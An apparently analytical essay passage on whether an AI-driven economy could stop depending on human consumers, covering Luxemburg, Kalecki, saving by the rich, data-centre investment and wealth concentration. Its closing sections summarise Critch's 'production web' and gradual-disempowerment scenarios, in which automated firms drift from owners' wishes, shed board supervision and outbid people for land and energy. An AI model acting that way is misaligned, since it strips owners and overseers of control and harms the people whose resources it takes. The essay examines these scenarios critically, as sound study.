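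Rosa Luxemburg, the Polish-German revolutionary, attacked him at length in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), where she called machines that exist only to build more machines an "untiring merry-go-round in thin air". Owners don't consume the profits they reinvest, and workers can buy only what their wages cover, so she could find no one for whose sake production kept growing.

Luxemburg also objected to his method, because tables that balance on paper are no evidence that real owners behave as the tables show. She noted that he had to assume the total wage bill was falling, when wage bills were growing in every capitalist country.

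His one piece of real evidence was that industries making production goods were growing faster than those making consumer goods. Luxemburg answers with an observation by the German socialist Karl Kautsky. Peasants once grew flax and made their own linen with their own tools. By Kautsky's time, hundreds of firms might contribute to one shirt, including those that made the rails and locomotives to carry the cotton. Most of those firms never sold anything to consumers, but all of them depended on somebody buying shirts. For the same reason, a rise in business-to-business revenue today doesn't by itself show that firms depend less on consumers.

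Bukharin, a leading Bolshevik who disagreed with Luxemburg on much else, explained why firms can seem to form a closed loop of buyers and sellers when they don't. At any one moment, an ironworks that buys coal and a mine that buys machinery seem to be each other's customers. But a year later, some of the machines are in textile mills, making more cloth with fewer workers, and someone has to buy that cloth. Bukharin adds that producing the extra coal requires more miners, who need food and clothes.

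His point about miners was reasonable in 1925, but it fails if machines also do the mining. His point about cloth depends on owners continuing to build textile mills. If they built only mines, ironworks and machine shops, there would be no unsold cloth. Bukharin commented that the last remaining worker in such an economy might as well spend the day spitting at the ceiling. That is a fair criticism of the economy's purpose, but it does not show that its firms would make losses.

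### Why owners would keep investing

Kalecki thought Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg had made different mistakes. Tugan-Baranovsky had shown that growth could continue at any level of consumption if investment was high enough, but he took for granted that it would be. Luxemburg treated investment as a decision made by all owners together, who hold back because they know that no final market exists. Actual owners decide separately, so a steelmaker builds a new mill if the mill looks profitable, whoever buys the steel.

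Kalecki admired Tugan-Baranovsky's claim that producing coal and steel is as justified as producing bread, if it is profitable. An economy that people ran for their common benefit would aim at consumption, but firms that compete for profit have no such common aim. A single firm has no reason to care whether the chain of buyers that begins with its customer ever ends with a person. This supports the decoupling argument more than any of the tables do.

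Firms still need some reason to expand, and Kalecki thought technical progress gave them one. An owner who invests today expects an advantage over competitors who invested yesterday, because today's equipment is better. Chip buyers now have a similar motive. Kalecki did not think this motive would reliably produce enough investment to keep existing equipment in use. For that, he gave more weight to government purchases, especially of weapons, as long as the government paid for them by borrowing or by taxing owners.

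He also worried about what happens when owners become more cautious. If they have been expanding their equipment at a rate r while a share δ wears out, and they decide to expand at a lower rate r′, sales fall to a fraction

$$\frac{r' + \delta}{r + \delta}$$

of their earlier level, assuming that owners' consumption moves in line with investment. Suppose owners halve their planned growth. In the machine economy that grows at 4%, the fraction is 7/9, so sales fall by 22%. In the one that grows at 22%, it is 16/27, and sales fall by 41%. Idle machines then give owners a reason to cut investment again. The economy that depends least on consumers is thus the most exposed to a change of mood among investors, and Kalecki saw no guarantee that it would return to its old path.

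Scholars disagree about how close this is to Luxemburg's own view. Bellofiore (2022), in *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki*, interprets her theory as one of too little investment, not too little consumption, which would make Kalecki something of a successor. Charron (2018), in *The Economic Theories of Rosa Luxemburg and Michal Kalecki*, argues that Kalecki changed her theory almost beyond recognition. On either reading, her doubts about investment have held up better than her claim that growth is impossible without outside buyers.

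### What a machine is worth if it never pays out

An investor might still ask why anyone would pay for a share in the coal and iron loop. The price of an asset normally depends on what its owner expects to receive from it, such as rent, interest or dividends. A firm that reinvests all its earnings pays its owners nothing now, but investors may value it highly because they expect large payments later.

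The machine economy shows how far this can go. An owner can earn 25% a year there by holding a machine, so investors discount future payouts at 25%. If payouts begin in a year and grow at a steady rate g, one machine is worth

$$V = \frac{\text{payout}}{0.25 - g}$$

If the owner takes out 70% of the machine's output, the payout is 0.21 and grows at 4%, so V is 0.21/0.21, or 1. If the owner takes out 10%, the payout is 0.03 but grows at 22%, so V is 0.03/0.03, again 1. An owner who takes nothing for 20 years will then have about 87 machines, and the right to start consuming their output at that point is also worth exactly one machine today.

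The value is the same however long the owner waits for a payout, as long as the wait eventually ends. If the payout is zero forever, the formula gives 0/0. The owner never receives anything, so the present value of the payouts is zero. The machine can then keep its price only because each buyer expects to find another buyer, which economists call a bubble.

This objection is better than the claim that firms will run out of customers, but it does not require the eventual consumers to be ordinary workers. One owner who plans to spend lavishly in 2060 is enough to give the machines value in 2026. Some owners might also want the machines for the power or security they bring, which would give the machines value even without any payout. An economy with very little human consumption therefore need not be a bubble, and the objection fails even against the strong form of decoupling if whoever holds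 the assets has some use for them.

Bubbles can also last because investors don't know which firms will never pay out. For a long time, a firm that reinvests everything because it has excellent prospects looks the same as one that will reinvest forever.

### How much investment is too much

An economy can also overinvest in a stricter sense, which economists call dynamic inefficiency. Such an economy has so much capital that people could consume more today and in every future year if they invested less.

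Suppose an economy grows at 3% a year for reasons unrelated to its number of machines, such as a growing population, and its machines wear out at 5% a year. Keeping one extra machine for each group of people then takes 0.08 of a machine a year for replacement and expansion. If the extra machine produces output worth 0.2 of a machine a year, people can consume 0.12 more. If the economy already has so many machines that another one adds only 0.06, keeping it uses more than it produces, and people consume 0.02 less every year.

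In 1989, the economists Andrew Abel, Gregory Mankiw, Lawrence Summers and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a practical test for overinvestment. They compared the total income of capital owners, before depreciation, with the economy's total investment. If capital income is always higher, capital provides something for people to consume and the economy is not overinvesting. If investment is always higher, people keep putting more into capital than they get out of it. The United States passed in every year from 1929 onwards, as did the other large rich economies they examined. François Geerolf, a French economist, later revised the figures, partly to remove income from land, and found that no advanced economy clearly passed and that Japan and South Korea failed outright.

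In Kalecki's simplest economy, profits minus investment equal owners' consumption, so the economy passes the test for dynamic efficiency whenever owners consume anything. It can fail if workers save, because their savings can then pay for investment that profits don't cover. But workers would have little to save if AI had eliminated most wages, so a decoupled economy could easily be dynamically efficient. In the machine economy with 10% consumption, for example, each machine earns 0.3, of which 0.27 is invested.

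Dynamic inefficiency is therefore a weak objection to decoupling, although it accurately describes one way an investment boom can go wrong. A country can pass the test while most of its people have nothing, because the test measures total consumption regardless of who consumes.

### China's two decades of high investment

China offers the best available evidence on how long a large economy can rely on investment. In World Bank figures, its gross investment has been around 40% of GDP or higher since about 2004, reaching roughly 47% around 2010 and about 40% in 2024. Household consumption has been about 40% of GDP or less for most of that time, compared with 68% in the United States.

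Investment can evidently take up a very large share of output for twenty years. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* lists China, the Soviet Union and the United States as countries where growth led by investment and government spending eventually ended, and describes China's shift towards consumer spending as painful. That is fair, but people who lose their jobs at the start of such a period could wait twenty years for it to end.

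China's returns on investment did decline. In 2010 it invested about 47% of GDP and grew by more than 10%, so each percentage point of growth took between four and five points of investment. In 2024 it invested about 40% and grew by 5%, so each point of growth took eight. Much of the money had gone into housing, and from 2021 many developers could not pay their debts.

China is an imperfect guide to an AI economy for several reasons. State banks and local governments kept lending and building when private investors might have stopped, which partly addressed Kalecki's worry that investors would lose confidence. Foreigners bought much of what Chinese households didn't, and the surplus in goods trade passed $1 trillion in 2025. Chinese workers also save a large part of their income, and Kalecki's equation allows investment to exceed profits when workers save. Most importantly, household consumption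 grew several times over during the boom. Its share of the economy was low, but firms employed hundreds of millions of people and paid them rising wages. China therefore shows that investment can lead an economy for decades, but its economy never stopped needing workers.

### AI data centres in 2025 and 2026

By that standard, the AI spending boom is much smaller. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' combined capital spending at $410 billion in 2025 and their plans for 2026 at 77% more. Some of that money pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and some is spent outside the United States. In early 2026, Citadel Securities estimated AI spending at $650 billion, or 2% of American GDP. It also counted about 2,800 data centres that companies planned to build in the United States.

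AI investment is far too small to replace consumer spending. It amounts to 2% of American GDP, or about a ninth of private investment. If households cut their spending by a tenth, the economy would lose demand worth almost 7% of GDP, and AI investment would have to more than quadruple to fill the gap.

AI spending has nevertheless contributed a lot to growth, because growth depends on changes in spending and AI spending has risen so quickly. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American GDP but 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. In the first quarter of 2026, investment of all kinds added more than three times as much to growth as consumption did, according to Advisor Perspectives. Such comparisons make the boom look more important than it is. American companies import many of their servers and chips,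 and those purchases add nothing to GDP. Some of the money and electricity would also have gone to other uses without the boom.

Whether the spending can continue depends on who will pay to use the data centres. Suppose the $650 billion buys assets that last eight years on average, since chips may last five years and buildings last decades, and that investors want a 10% return. The assets must then earn about $122 billion a year after running costs. If companies spent the same amount every year, after eight years they would need to earn about $975 billion a year.

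People pay some of this directly through subscriptions, and indirectly when they buy from companies that advertise online. Advertising and retail sales also fund much of the construction, since Alphabet and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertisers and Amazon runs the country's largest online store. Consumers are therefore still helping to fund investment that might one day make the economy less dependent on them.

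Most of the hoped-for growth has to come from business customers. They could free up $975 billion a year by replacing about ten million employees who cost nearly $100,000 each, and this money is worth as much to a data centre owner as any other revenue. But a delivery company or an insurer that rents computing power will keep paying only while it has customers of its own, and some of those customers were the employees who were replaced.

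AI companies can also be each other's customers. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would build data centres full of Nvidia's chips. This arrangement resembles a small piece of Tugan-Baranovsky's loop, except that OpenAI sells its product to hundreds of millions of people and needs that revenue, or the expectation of it, to keep raising money. Suppliers often finance their customers, which is sound if the customers eventually earn enough from somebody else.

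Investors will find it hard to tell from profits alone whether that is happening. A cloud company that pays $10 billion for chips and buildings deducts the cost from its profits over the years it expects to use them, while its suppliers record their sales immediately. Total profits therefore rise during the construction boom, as Kalecki's equation implies, whether or not the data centres later have paying customers.

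## Owners who save rather than spend

Under the weak form of decoupling, people still own everything, so the profits of data centres and automated firms ultimately go to them. But the few who own most of it spend only a small part of what they earn. Kalecki's equation implies that owners as a group would get back whatever they spent, but that gives no single owner a reason to spend.

### Why the rich save so much

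Showing that rich people save a larger share of their income is surprisingly hard. People normally save much of the extra money from an unusually good year, so a single year's data makes the rich look thriftier than they are. In a 2004 paper, the economists Karen Dynan, Jonathan Skinner and Stephen Zeldes dealt with this by also sorting American families by signs of long-run income, such as education and earnings in other years, and found that the rich still saved a larger share. In one of their data sets, which followed families from 1983 to 1989, the saving rate was about 1% in the lowest-earning fifth, 24% in the highest fifth and 51% in the top 1%. These figures measure saving as growth in wealth, so they include rising asset prices as well as money families deliberately put aside.

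In the standard theory, people save to spend later, mostly in retirement. The economist Christopher Carroll argued in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (2000) that this can't explain the largest fortunes, because very rich people don't spend down their wealth in old age. The wish to leave money to children doesn't seem to explain these fortunes either, since old people without children also hold on to their wealth. He proposed that people value wealth for itself, or for the power and status that come with it, and that this motive grows stronger relative to the desire to consume as they get richer.

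A simplified version of his model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an extra unit of consumption is worth 1/C² to someone who already consumes C, and an extra unit of wealth is worth 1/(W + 1) to someone who keeps W. People divide their resources so that the two are equal:

$$\frac{1}{C^2} = \frac{1}{W+1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad W = C^2 - 1$$

| Total resources | Consumed | Kept as wealth | Share consumed |
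|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| 109 | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 10,099 | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |

Everyone in the table has the same tastes. The richest person consumes a hundred times as much as the poorest and still keeps 99% of the total.

Why people hold wealth affects what they eventually do with it. People who save for security will spend some of it in a bad year. Those who want status need to stay ahead of other rich people, who are also saving, so they may never have enough. Someone who wants influence might buy a newspaper or a controlling stake in a company, but such purchases add nothing to final demand. Giving does add to demand when, for example, a foundation buys vaccines for people who couldn't have afforded them.

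The simplified model also predicts that a country will save a rising share of its income as it grows richer, but the United States has not done so over the past century. Perhaps people compare their wealth with other people's, so their saving depends more on their rank than on how much they have. If so, AI would raise saving mainly by concentrating income, and much less by increasing total income.

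Rising share prices can add far more to wealth than to spending. The Hong Kong columnist 城北徐公 (2026) reports in *財經視野｜美國前1%家庭坐擁32.5%財富 誰來消費？* that American households' shareholdings rose from $63.3 trillion to $74 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. The consulting firm RSM (2026) cites a Federal Reserve estimate that households spend about 1.2 cents more for each extra dollar of share wealth. At that rate, the $10.7 trillion gain would add about $126 billion to spending, or 0.6% of annual American consumer spending. The richest 1% own about half of all shares and mutual funds, while the poorer half of the country owns 0.6%.

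### How much the richest tenth buys

Estimates of the share of US consumer spending that comes from the top tenth of Americans by income differ greatly. The research firm Moody's Analytics put it at 49.2% in mid-2025, a figure that circulated widely that year, and later lowered its estimate to 45.8% after correcting for taxes, according to a Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished. The main official survey, by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), put the share at 22.9% in 2024. If the top tenth did account for nearly half of consumer spending, weak decoupling would already be well advanced.

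The gap comes from how the two organisations measure spending. BLS asks households what they bought. Moody's estimates each group's saving from Federal Reserve data on assets, then subtracts it from the group's disposable income to get spending. Any saving the estimate misses is therefore counted as spending. If a family earns 100 after tax and saves 30, but the data show only 15 of that saving, its spending is estimated at 85 instead of 70.

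Antoine Levy, an economist at Berkeley, pointed out that the top tenth receives only about 30% to 37% of income after taxes and benefits. If households together spend 95 of every 100 dollars of disposable income, then on Moody's revised figure the top tenth would spend 43.5 dollars while receiving at most 37. Rich people can spend more than their income by selling shares or borrowing against them, but it is hard to believe that the whole top tenth does so year after year.

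The official survey probably errs in the other direction. Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, explains that people with very high incomes are the least willing to answer, and that the survey now captures less than 60% of the spending in the national accounts. An experimental government series fills in the missing categories and gives 25.7% for 2023, though it still relies on the survey to divide spending between rich and poor. Devens (2026), in *Measuring Spending in the Survey of Consumer Finances*, used a Federal Reserve survey that makes a special effort to include wealthy families. By 城北徐公's account of the Fed's research, the top tenth does about 28% of the spending, whether ranked by income or wealth.

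| Estimate | Top tenth's share | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics, 2025 | 45.8% | Disposable income minus estimated saving |
| Federal Reserve survey | About 28% | Survey with extra wealthy families |
| Experimental government series, 2023 | 25.7% | BLS survey matched to the national accounts |
| BLS survey, 2024 | 22.9% | Households report their purchases |

Mark Zandi, who produces the Moody's estimates, has said he wouldn't insist on the level but would "fight hard" for the claim that the share has risen over 30 to 35 years. The evidence for that rise is mixed at best. Dallas Fed economists applied a version of his method to the top fifth and got almost the same level, about 57% in the 2020s, but found that the share was already 53% in the 1990s. The experimental series shows 26.3% in 2000, slightly more than in 2023. Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026)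 reports that the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics also finds a stable share for the wealthiest households, although at about 40%. The New York Fed (2026) found that high-income households have accounted for most of the recent growth in retail spending, but a few years of faster growth needn't change the overall share much.

The top tenth of households seems most likely to account for between a quarter and a third of consumer spending, so ordinary households still do most of the buying. If the share is 28%, the top tenth would have to spend about 3.6 times as much as it does now to replace everyone else's spending.

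The top tenth could replace much of everyone else's spending if it also received their income. On the figures above, it saves between 11% and 28% of its disposable income. If it received all disposable income and saved 20%, consumer spending would fall from 95% to 80% of disposable income. That would be enough to cause a severe slump if no other buyer appeared, but households would still be the main buyers. If the income went instead to people who save half of it, as the top 1% did in the 1980s data, spending would fall to about 50%. Weak decoupling therefore requires income to become concentrated among people much richer than the doctors and lawyers who make up much of the top tenth.

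### When the savings of the rich become other people's debts

Money that rich people save stays in the economy. Firms can use it to build machines, as in Kalecki's equation, or other people can borrow and spend it. The economists Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi studied which of these happened in the United States after 1980.

*The Saving Glut of the Rich* (2020) estimates saving by the top 1% in two ways, as income minus consumption and as growth in wealth after removing price gains. By both measures, the top 1% saved more each year than before the early 1980s, by roughly 3% of national income. Investment did not rise to match. The paper also traces financial assets to the final borrower, so that a share in a bank counts partly as a claim on the families with mortgages from that bank. A large part of the extra saving went to borrowers outside the top tenth of households, and after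 the 2008 crisis more of it went to the government.

Lending of this kind supports consumer spending for a while, then weakens it. Mian, Straub and Sufi call the later stage indebted demand. Suppose rich families lend 100 to poorer ones, who spend it all, so sales rise by 100. At 5% interest, the borrowers then pay the lenders 5 a year. If the borrowers would have spent all of that and the lenders spend a fifth of it, total spending is 4 lower every year. New loans of 4 would fill the gap for one year, but they would raise the debt to 104 and the next interest bill to 5.2.

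A lower interest rate also helps temporarily. If the rate halves to 2.5%, borrowers can carry a debt of 200 for the same annual payment of 5, so they can borrow and spend another 100. But repeated halving eventually stops helping, and each round leaves borrowers with more debt to service when the rate rises again. On this account, inequality partly caused the low interest rates and high household debt before 2008.

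Indebted demand, in which households keep spending up by borrowing the savings of the rich, fits the last forty years better than a future with little paid work. Lenders want borrowers who can repay, and a family that has permanently lost its wages cannot get a mortgage. The state could borrow instead, as long as it had some source of revenue. Indebted demand also depends on a shortage of profitable investment. If AI makes new data centres and robots profitable enough, the rich will put their savings into those, interest rates will tend to rise, and total spending can hold up without households borrowing to buy groceries. The danger is therefore greatest during a slow transition, while workers still earn enough to borrow and firms do not yet have enough profitable projects to absorb the savings.

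### When workers earn too little to save

*Robots Are Us* (2015), by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, reaches a gloomy conclusion by almost the opposite route, modeling an economy with too little saving. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff describes the problem as people being unable to afford what robots produce, but in the model they mainly can't afford the capital that production requires.

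People in the model work when young and live on their savings when old. Firms make goods from code and physical capital. Young people either write code or do work that software can't do, represented in the model by the priesthood. Then an invention makes code last longer. At first, firms compete for programmers, wages rise, priests retrain as programmers, and young people save more, which pays for more capital. But because old code keeps working, new programmers have to compete with everything earlier generations wrote, and their wages fall.

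Lower wages mean less saving, and in this economy the savings of the young become the next generation's entire capital stock. If young people earn 100 and save half, they take 50 into old age as capital. If wages drop to 40, they take 20. The old don't make up the difference, because they spend everything before they die. With enough code and too little equipment to run it on, output can be lower than it would have been without the invention. In general the economy settles at this poorer level rather than collapsing.

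The fall in capital weakens the claim that automation must make an economy richer, but it depends heavily on old people consuming all their wealth. Kotlikoff defends this assumption by saying there is hardly any evidence that people care much about later generations. Carroll's rich savers don't need to care about them, because they enjoy holding wealth. They die with most of it, and their heirs inherit the capital whether or not anyone intended it. The fall in capital also matters less if workers were never the main source of saving, and in the United States the richest tenth already owns 88% of shares and funds, by 城北徐公's figures.

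*Robots Are Us* applies to a society in which ordinary workers supply most of the capital and leave little behind when they die, but not to one in which long-lived fortunes or funds do the saving. Kotlikoff reports that journals have repeatedly rejected the paper as too conjectural. That is a slightly odd objection to a model that works through the consequences of an assumption, unless the assumption itself is the problem.

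### Who gains when machines can replace workers

Once wages matter little, people's incomes depend on what they own. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz explained in a 2019 chapter on AI and income distribution that a machine that can do a person's job lowers wages just as an extra job seeker would, and the gain goes to the owners of whatever remains scarce. Wages may recover if the scarce resource is ordinary capital, because firms can build more of it, but they stay low if it is land or minerals, which nobody can make. A worker who also owned a large enough share of the scarce resource would still gain overall.

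*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. If 100 machines earn 0.10 each, their owners receive 10. If the owners build another 100 but there aren't enough workers to use them, earnings per machine might fall to 0.04, and the owners would receive only 8 in total while workers became more valuable. Accumulation used to limit itself in this way. But if the new machines need no workers, earnings per machine might fall only to 0.09, and the owners would receive 18.

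Without that limit, the distribution of income would grow to resemble the distribution of capital. Trammell and Patel measure both with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They estimate that it is above 0.9 for stocks, and 42% of Americans own no stocks. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer 50% of Americans, and they expect it to gain little from automation because automated production doesn't require suburban houses. They also think the best investments will remain closed to small savers. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, partly because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology.

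Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up. They have grown by importing equipment for workers who previously had little of it, and Korinek and Stiglitz argued in 2021 that this stops helping when machines can run without the workers.

Critics have mostly attacked the essay's assumptions. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that such economic debates often rest on unstated assumptions. The most important one here is secure property. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, finds it contradictory to imagine AI dominating everything while property law stays the same. One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* argued in a comment on the essay that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital that people can't easily buy through an index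 fund, and that AI systems would be better than their owners at identifying which kinds were worth having. He expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero.

That would turn weak decoupling into strong decoupling. The objection is more convincing about control than about legal ownership. A shareholder who can't understand what a company does still has a claim on its dividends, as most shareholders do today, but the claim is worth only as much as a court or a government can make the company pay.

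### Do the heaviest savers end up owning everything?

Trammell and Patel argue that, even among people, almost everything would eventually belong to those who started rich, saved the most and took the right amount of risk. A participant in an online debate about power-seeking companies thought this would take a very long time. He estimated that if the average owner saves 99% of income and someone else saves 95%, that person's share of the world falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold.

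The sum is easy to redo. If everyone earns the same return, and wealth grows in proportion to the share of income that its owner reinvests, someone who saves a share s keeps this fraction of their original share of the economy:

$$\text{fraction kept} = 10{,}000^{\,s/0.99\;-\;1}$$

For s = 0.95, it is 69%, a loss of about 31%. Larger differences in saving have a far greater effect.

| Share of income saved | Fraction of original share kept | Growth of own wealth | Consumption compared with an average owner who started equal |
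|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 10,000-fold | 1 |
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold | 3.4 |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300-fold | 4.3 |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold | 0.5 |
| 0% | 0.01% | None | 0.01 |

Heavy savers eventually hold most of the wealth, but an owner can consume several times as much as they do and still keep a substantial share for a very long time. Even the person who saves half becomes 105 times richer, although their share almost vanishes. This is a comfortable form of what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. A 10,000-fold expansion would take about 310 years at 3% growth, but only 41 years at the 25% growth rate of the machine economy with no consumption.

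Unequal returns may matter more than unequal saving. If two people both save 99% but one earns a tenth less on each investment, that person's share falls to 40% of its original size over the same expansion. Small savers who can't invest in private AI companies could easily face a larger gap in returns. Taxes, wars and reckless heirs all narrow wealth gaps, but Trammell and Patel expect the rich to use trusts that limit how quickly their heirs can spend.

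### Giving everyone a share

If consumption is low because ownership is concentrated, spreading ownership should raise it. In the toy economy after the layoffs, wages are 10 and profits 90, and rich owners spend only 15 of the profits, so total consumption is 25. If the same 90 goes to the whole population as dividends and people spend three quarters of it, consumption rises to 77.5, slightly more than the 75 of the original economy. The output that needs some other buyer falls from 75 to 22.5.

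People might not spend three quarters of their dividends. In a recent Federal Reserve survey, families said that within a year they would spend 22% of an unexpected payment worth a month's income, save 47% and use 30% to repay debt, according to Market Business News' *More US families face heavy debt payments despite rising wealth* (2026). At that rate, dividends of 90 would add about 20 to consumption, hardly more than the rich owners were already spending. But the families were answering about a hypothetical single payment, and people generally spend much more of an income they expect every year, especially if it has replaced their wages.

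Broad ownership is harder to maintain than to create. Some families would sell their shares to pay for a wedding or an operation, and without wages they couldn't buy them back. Trammell and Patel suggest that a limit on how fast people can spend their capital might therefore be necessary. For the rich, they consider a minimum spending rate, like the 5% of assets that American foundations must pay out each year. Such a rule would create customers directly, but 5% is too low for a fast-growing economy, because an owner who earns 25% a year could obey it and still see their fortune grow by 20%. Their main proposal is capital taxes, but they also suggest helping small investors pool their money and encouraging firms to list on public markets, which would narrow the gap in returns.

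None of this gives firms a reason to employ people. A family that used to earn 60 in wages and now receives 60 in dividends buys the same groceries, and the shop can be fully automated. People would matter to the economy again as customers and have the money to live well, but they would depend on a property right and no longer on being useful.

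## Automated agents as buyers

If rich owners don't spend enough and most people can't afford to, firms might try to sell to machines. Rushkoff (2025), in *When AIs become consumers*, attributes this idea to technology billionaires, though he names nobody who has proposed it. In his account, AI systems earn cryptocurrency by doing tasks for companies and spend it on the energy, memory and processing power they need to do more tasks.

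The account leaves out who pays for the tasks. If an insurer pays an AI system to handle claims, and the system spends the money on electricity, the electricity is just another input into insurance.

### Whose money the agent spends

Suppose an AI service buys $100 of computing time without a person approving the purchase. The data centre receives $100, but whether the AI is a new final buyer depends on whose money it spends and what the computing is for.

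The money an automated agent spends may belong to a person or a firm. When a traveller asks an assistant to plan a holiday, for example, the assistant may spend the traveller's money on computing time to compare thousands of routes. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues describe this kind of relationship when they define AI agents as systems that pursue goals on behalf of principals, the people or organisations they act for. Similarly, a translation company's software may rent computing time from whichever data centre is cheapest that hour. The company then has to recover the cost from its customers.

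An agent could also hold its own wealth and buy computing time to keep itself running or to prove theorems that nobody has asked for. These purchases would make sense even if nobody bought anything further down the supply chain. I will call such software an independent agent.

| Whose $100 it is | What the computing is for | When the purchases stop |
|---|---|---|
| A person's | Planning that person's holiday | When the person can't or won't pay |
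| A firm's | Translations that the firm sells | When customers stop ordering translations |
| The agent's own | An aim of the agent's own | When the agent's wealth runs out |

Only the independent agent, which spends its own money, adds a final buyer. Software can make every purchasing decision and still be spending someone else's money, just as a fund manager may choose every share in a pension fund while the money belongs to the pensioners.

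Agents that buy for people could still change markets a good deal, even though the customers would be the same people. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, expects these agents to hunt for every coupon and cancel forgotten subscriptions, according to remarks reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *No, DataCenters are Not Crowding-Out Other Investments*. Companies would profit less from inattentive customers and more from better products.

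### A loop of steel and mining robots

A thought experiment from 2016 describes how an economy might lose its human buyers in small steps. A company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor with a search algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software, and each change raises profits. Later an automated investment fund buys its shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. People now call the result an ascended economy.

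In a closed production loop, firms sell to each other and hardly at all to people. In the essay's simplest example, one firm builds mining robots out of steel and another uses the robots to produce steel. If a robot takes 8 tonnes of steel to build and produces 10 tonnes before it wears out, the loop can grow by a quarter every round without an outside customer.

The essay then raised an objection to its own example. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so even a chain of a hundred firms should end with a human customer. A loop that delivers nothing to anyone would form only by accident, because nobody gains by financing it. People also financed the first companies, so they should remain the ultimate shareholders, however many funds stand in between.

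This is a better explanation of how companies start than of what they do later. A steelmaker that began by supplying carmakers might later sell all its steel to a robot builder that pays more, even if nobody intends to create a loop.

The stronger objection is that the loop needs things it can't make. If people own the ore, the land and the power stations, they will want rent, and when they spend it they become the loop's final customers. A loop can do without people only if its firms own these resources or take them by force.

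The essay mentions a real accident in which two pricing algorithms pushed the listed price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. The example shows how easily software can produce an absurd price, but a purchase at that price is harder because the buyer needs to have the money.

People might also create independent buyers deliberately. A philanthropist could endow an automated charity that supports mathematical research forever. According to the essay, such bodies would probably matter little, because their influence would match their share of all wealth, perhaps 0.1%. But a fund that started with 0.1% and grew at 25% a year, while everyone else's wealth grew at 20%, would own half of all wealth after about 170 years.

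### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) describes how competition, rather than accident, could lead to a closed loop. He calls this scenario the production web.

1. Software that analyses a company's finances and staff lets managers automate most of their own work. Companies that hold back fall behind.
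2. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction and utilities begin trading with one another. Together with robotic factories, they can make everything they need.
3. Software and robots replace the remaining workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
4. The companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, so courts find no harm to consumers. They also switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators little to audit.
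5. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.
6. The companies stop needing to appease anyone, and gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to survive.

In a second version of the scenario, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate themselves to keep up, and countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow quickly, which pushes stricter countries to follow. All three versions end the same way, and Critch argues that competitive pressure would lead there by one route or another, so correcting a single company or AI system would not be enough.

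The weakest part of the story is the companies' aim, which Critch describes loosely as maximising production. A critic asked in the comments why any company would have that aim if its software did what its shareholders wanted. A company can invest as efficiently as its rivals and still let its owners decide what to do with the proceeds. An automated chief executive that keeps building factories while the company's owners run out of food has failed them. On this view, the story depends on badly aligned AI, and competition only explains why boards would use it.

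Critch answered that software can follow its owners' wishes to varying degrees. At first, the automated chief executive checks its plans with the board, but the board notices that the meetings slow the company down and asks for fewer. Every board would like all companies to slow down, but none can arrange it, and antitrust law may forbid them to try. Small departures from the owners' wishes can then accumulate. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted and nobody corrected the errors, about 37% would remain after 10,000 decisions.

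The boards are in the same position as the seven firms in the layoff model, with supervision in place of wages. How far a supervised company falls behind depends on how much supervision slows its growth. If unsupervised companies grow at 25% a year, a company that supervision slows to 24.75% will still be 96% as large after 20 years as an unsupervised rival that started at the same size, while one slowed to 12.5% will be 12% as large. Critch and his critics disagreed largely about which of these cases is more realistic, and neither side had measurements.

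Another commenter doubted that governments would do nothing. They argued that a handful of powerful states could force companies to slow down, and that those states' leaders would have strong reason to do so if their own AI advisers warned them that they were about to die. This argument depends on political power, so it applies even if companies have no human customers.

The story also shows how software that buys for a firm could become an independent buyer without anyone giving it property. Shareholders might keep their legal title but lose the ability to collect profits or stop the spending. The company's purchases of new factories would then serve only the software's plan.

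### Who gets the land and energy

Kulveit and colleagues have a similar worry, but they don't assume a closed loop. They expect companies to let AI systems choose investments, suppliers and staff, because companies that insist on human approval will be slower. Regulation may add to the pressure, since employing people brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that largely don't apply to AI systems. People may also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which would make them easier to replace.

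In relative disempowerment, the milder of the two outcomes, most economic activity might go into computing infrastructure and calculations that are no use to people. Absolute disempowerment could begin when AI-driven businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Supply chains for human goods might also decay as people's share of spending falls. Entertainment and some drugs could remain cheap while housing and food became unaffordable.

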